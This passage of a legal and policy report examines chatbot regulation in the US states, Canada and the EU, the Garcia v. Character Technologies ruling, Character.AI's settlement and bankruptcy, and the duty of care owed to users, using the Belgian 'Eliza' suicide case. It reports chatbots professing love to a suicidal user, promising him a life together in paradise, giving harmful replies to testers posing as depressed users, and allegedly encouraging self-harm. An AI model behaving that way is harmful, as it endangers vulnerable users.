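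By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. Ten of the bills that passed had provisions for minors. The commission noted that several states had focused on minors because a White House order discouraging burdensome state AI laws made an exception for child safety. This exception gave lawmakers a practical reason to use teenage victims as examples.

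The commission found documented harm among adults as well as minors and recommended that Virginia reduce extreme harms "for all users". It also saw no useful policy distinction between chatbots sold as companions and general chatbots that people use as companions. Pierre's case would support the finding about adults, but the report's opening chapters do not mention him. Bill analyses from any of the 16 states may cite the case.

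### Canada

In June 2026, the Canadian government introduced its Safe Social Media bill, which would create a regulator for social media and AI chatbots. McLauchlan (2026), in *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide*, reported that chatbot makers would have to build in crisis intervention for self-harm, suicide and violence, and could be fined if they did not. The article's subheading says the bill would hold providers "liable for harms", but a fine goes to the state and does not compensate a family.

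McLauchlan discussed the bill alongside the death of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old Canadian developer whose mother had just sued OpenAI over it in California. She did not mention the Belgian case, and no official Canadian document is known to cite it.

### Belgium and the European Union

In Belgium, Michel had commented on the case directly and set up his working group on the draft AI Act. He also said that citizens needed protection from AI applications that "pose a significant risk". No proposals from the group have come to light. Dewitte and De Ketelaere's complaint also cited the suicide, but it was a private filing, not an official finding.

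The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, written before Pierre's death, already prohibited harmful subliminal techniques. In June 2023, less than three months after La Libre's story, the European Parliament proposed adding "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and the final Act of 2024 includes those words. Given the timing, the case could have influenced that addition, but the Act does not mention the case, and the debate on manipulation was already two years old.

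The ban has applied since February 2025 and protects adults as well as children. It covers techniques that distort a person's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. In a case like Pierre's, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot's declarations of love were a purposefully manipulative technique rather than the unplanned output of a model trained to be engaging.

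The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more useful to families because it deals with compensation. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable when a defect causes death or medically recognised psychological harm. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness, but they must prove the defect and that it caused the harm. Courts may presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022, before Pierre died, and its text does not cite his case. It applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so his widow cannot use it.

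## What does the case add to the argument that AI companions owe users a duty of care?

The Belgian case mainly adds evidence of foreseeability. After 28 March 2023, a company selling companion chatbots could less easily claim that nobody would have expected a user to grow attached to one and then die by suicide. A negligence claim also has other elements, and Pierre's death does little to help prove them.

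### The negligence argument

A claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The argument for a duty is that a company that trains a chatbot to form attachments and offers it to the public can expect some users to be lonely or ill, and some to tell the chatbot they want to die. Because the company, not the user, controls the model, it should take reasonable care over how the model responds.

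Breach means doing less than a reasonable company would have done, for example by never testing how the chatbot replies to a suicidal user. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the user would probably have lived if the company had taken reasonable care. Damage is rarely disputed after a death.

### The ruling in Garcia's suit

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the suit. To decide such a request, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they make a plausible claim. Conway let most of Megan Garcia's claims proceed, but she did not find that Character.AI had been careless, that its app was defective or that it had caused Sewell Setzer's death. Garcia would still have had to prove all of that.

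The defendants relied on a Florida rule that nobody is liable for another person's suicide without a legal duty to prevent it. A hospital can take on that duty by confining a patient. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of Sewell, but argued that its duty came from its control over an app that she said targeted minors. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for this, but found a duty under a broader rule from a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision, which held that a duty arises "whenever a human endeavor creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk.

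Conway wrote that the complaint was "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew of the app's dangers. The warnings she described came from Google employees, who had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's output. That concern was much more general than a warning about suicide, but it was enough at this stage, so Garcia did not need the Belgian case to establish a duty. A jury might have wanted a more specific warning.

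Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Showing that Google should have noticed a newspaper report would not be enough. Conway inferred knowledge from the employees' research. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, objects that she could not yet consider what Google had done to correct the problems.

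The defendants argued that product liability law did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Her examples of design complaints included the lack of age checks and reporting tools, and the chatbots' human mannerisms. On this approach, Eliza's promise of a life together in paradise would be expression, while Chai's decisions to train the model to be more emotional and to release it without a response to suicidal messages would be design.

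The only claim Conway rejected outright was intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Garcia was not present when the chatbots talked to her son. Claire, who read her husband's conversations after he died, would have had the same problem.

AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes that existing law is flexible enough to handle harm from AI without new doctrines. The ruling only partly supports this, because no court later applied the existing doctrines to evidence.

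### Settlement and bankruptcy

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and the filings contained no admission of liability. *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the parties to a Texas suit told their court the deal would probably resolve similar cases too. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (CNN, 2026) reported five settled cases, including Garcia's.

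The settlement limits the ruling's value as precedent, because a district judge's decision does not bind other judges and no appeals court reviewed this one. Lawyers can still cite Conway's reasoning to persuade other courts. A lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* expected more suits if a court held an AI company directly liable for a death or injury, but Garcia's case settled without such a finding.

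Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits were probably not the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing figures from 404 Media, reports that in August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and spending far more on computing than on staff.

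A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company that files. People with claims over earlier deaths or injuries generally have to submit them in the bankruptcy. Unless insurance covers their claims, they share what remains after secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid. Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform and one of $20 million from Disney for a licence and some other assets. Nobody has said how much of this money will reach injured users. The settlement terms are secret, so it is also unclear whether Character.AI still owed the five families anything.

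The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. This generally means that a buyer is not liable for earlier harm, only for harm it causes itself. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December. Rijo (2026) reported in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* that the company had dropped a clause treating a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. The change helps families who have not been following the case.

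Google and the two founders are not in bankruptcy, so a family that has not settled may still be able to sue them. That makes Conway's rulings on Google more valuable than they looked in 2025. She allowed the aiding and abetting claim and a claim that Google had supplied a component of a defective product.

### What a competitor could have known, and when

Sewell is said to have begun using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, 17 days after La Libre's report, and he died 337 days after it. (Conway's order misprints the year of his death as 2025.)

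A competitor could not have redesigned its chatbot in seventeen days, but it could have read the news and run a test. English-language reports appeared within days of La Libre's. A competitor could have learned from them what the persona had reportedly written to Pierre, how easily journalists got harmful replies from the same app, and how Chai responded. It could not have learned how common such conversations were, how ill Pierre had been beforehand, or whether children faced the same danger.

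The date on which Sewell started matters less than it seems to, because Character.AI kept control of its chatbots after he signed up. The company could have changed them at any point in the ten and a half months he used them. Conway's order also dates the launch of its mobile app to May 2023, after the Belgian story had appeared in the international press. (Sewell presumably began on the website, although the order says he downloaded the app in April.)

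Even if it doubted Claire's account, a careful competitor could have posed as a depressed user, as De Standaard's reporters did, and found out in an afternoon whether its own chatbots might do the same thing. Garcia's suit came almost 19 months after La Libre's story. CNN reports that Character.AI added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources after the lawsuits.

No public evidence shows that anybody at Character.AI read about Pierre. But negligence also covers what a company should have known, and American courts have long held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries about its product and test it. One newspaper story is not a scientific discovery, as a defence lawyer would point out, but in the spring of 2023 there was very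 little research on deaths linked to companion chatbots, so news reports were much of what an expert could have followed.

### Would a jury hear about Pierre?

Judges restrict evidence of other incidents because each one can turn into a trial of its own, and because jurors may punish a defendant for something another company did. When the earlier incident involved a competitor's product, the claimant usually has to show that both products had the feature that allegedly made them dangerous. If that feature is the language model, the Belgian case probably doesn't qualify, since the two companies used different models. A claimant would do better to define the feature as the way the persona behaves.

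The purpose of the evidence also affects whether it is hearsay. La Libre's article is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that Eliza encouraged Pierre, but generally not if the lawyer offers it only to show that a warning was circulating. In the second case, the judge can tell jurors to consider the article only as evidence of the warning.

Chai's suicide notice might be more useful to a claimant than the death, because it is relevant to whether a company breached its duty. Federal rules stop a claimant from using a defendant's own later safety improvements to prove negligence, so Garcia could not have relied on Character.AI's pop-ups for that purpose. Most courts do not apply that bar to another company's improvements. Her lawyers could have argued that if a very small competitor could add a suicide notice within days, a company valued at $1 billion could have done so too. The defence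 would have replied that Vice got past Chai's notice at once, so a similar one might not have saved Sewell.

### Causation and suicide

Claire believes that her husband, Pierre, would still be alive without the chatbot Eliza. That would be hard to prove, and even if true, it would not show what caused Sewell's death. But a claimant would use Pierre's death only to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a press report can support that point without being right in every detail.

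This reply is weaker if Pierre would have died anyway, because then his death was not an example of the danger, and a competitor who ignored it overlooked much less. The journalists' tests avoid this problem because they showed what Chai's app would write to a suicidal user, regardless of why Pierre died.

The second difficulty is that courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation. They have made exceptions when the defendant had custody of the person, or when its wrongdoing caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. Many courts also reason that a suicide does not break the chain if the defendant had a duty to prevent it. Conway discussed suicide only in relation to duty and did not rule on whether it breaks the chain of causation.

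Pierre's death could support the last of these arguments, because it makes a later user's suicide seem more foreseeable. It cannot show that a particular user was unable to resist, which would require medical evidence about that person.

### Chatbot output as speech

The defendants in Garcia's suit argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims. They compared Character.AI's chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, just as an earlier case had allowed a beer seller to defend its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a model express anything. She cited a Supreme Court justice who had questioned whether a person makes an expressive choice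 when an AI system decides what to remove from a website.

The free speech group FIRE, on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, called the judge's analysis "cursory" and said that courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called the decision a "punt". The criticism is partly fair because the order left the main question open and the case settled before a higher court could answer it.

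A company might well win that argument in another court. In 2014, in the case of a man who had encouraged suicide online, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the parts of a state law that made it a crime to advise or encourage suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it. If a chatbot's words have the same protection as a person's, a claim based only on what Eliza wrote to Pierre would be hard to win. A claim that the operator never tested its product, or failed to refer a suicidal user to help, depends much less on punishing particular words. The tests and the missing helpline make the Belgian case more useful for this second kind of claim.

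### Adult users

Several of Garcia's arguments would not work for Pierre, a man in his thirties. One count relied on a Florida law that protects children under 16 from simulated sexual activity online. She also rejected any contract that Sewell had made as a minor. For her deception claim, she alleged that Sewell thought the chatbots were real, whereas Pierre knew that Eliza was not.

But the duty Conway recognised does not depend on age. She based it on the general risk the defendants created by releasing the app, after noting the lack of legal authority for Garcia's argument about control and minors. An adult's lawyer could use the same reasoning, and Pierre's death is better evidence of the risk to adults than Sewell's.

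Age would still affect the rest of the claim. A jury may expect fewer precautions for adults, who can choose risky products and may not want a company monitoring their private conversations. It may also assign more of the blame to an adult who died. Florida now generally bars a negligence claim if the injured person was more than half at fault. The best reply is that a person in a suicidal crisis often struggles to protect himself at any age, and that a crisis referral restricts an adult's freedom very little.

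Legal writers have made little use of the Belgian case in this debate. The two Belgian filings against Chai were based on data protection and product safety law, not negligence. No known American law article uses Pierre's death to argue for a duty of care.

Courts may soon have to decide whether chatbot companies owe a duty of care to adults such as Alice Carrier, whose mother is suing OpenAI. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a California man with bipolar disorder also sued the company in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. No 2026 ruling on duty in these or any other chatbot cases was known as of early December.

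OpenAI has contested foreseeability in a different kind of case, over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a Florida federal court it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Conway's test requires only that a company's product create a general risk of harm, not that the company predict what a particular user will do. If other judges adopt her test, an earlier death involving a competitor's chatbot can help establish a duty, but Pierre's death will be of almost no use to later claimants if judges instead ask what the company knew about the individual user.
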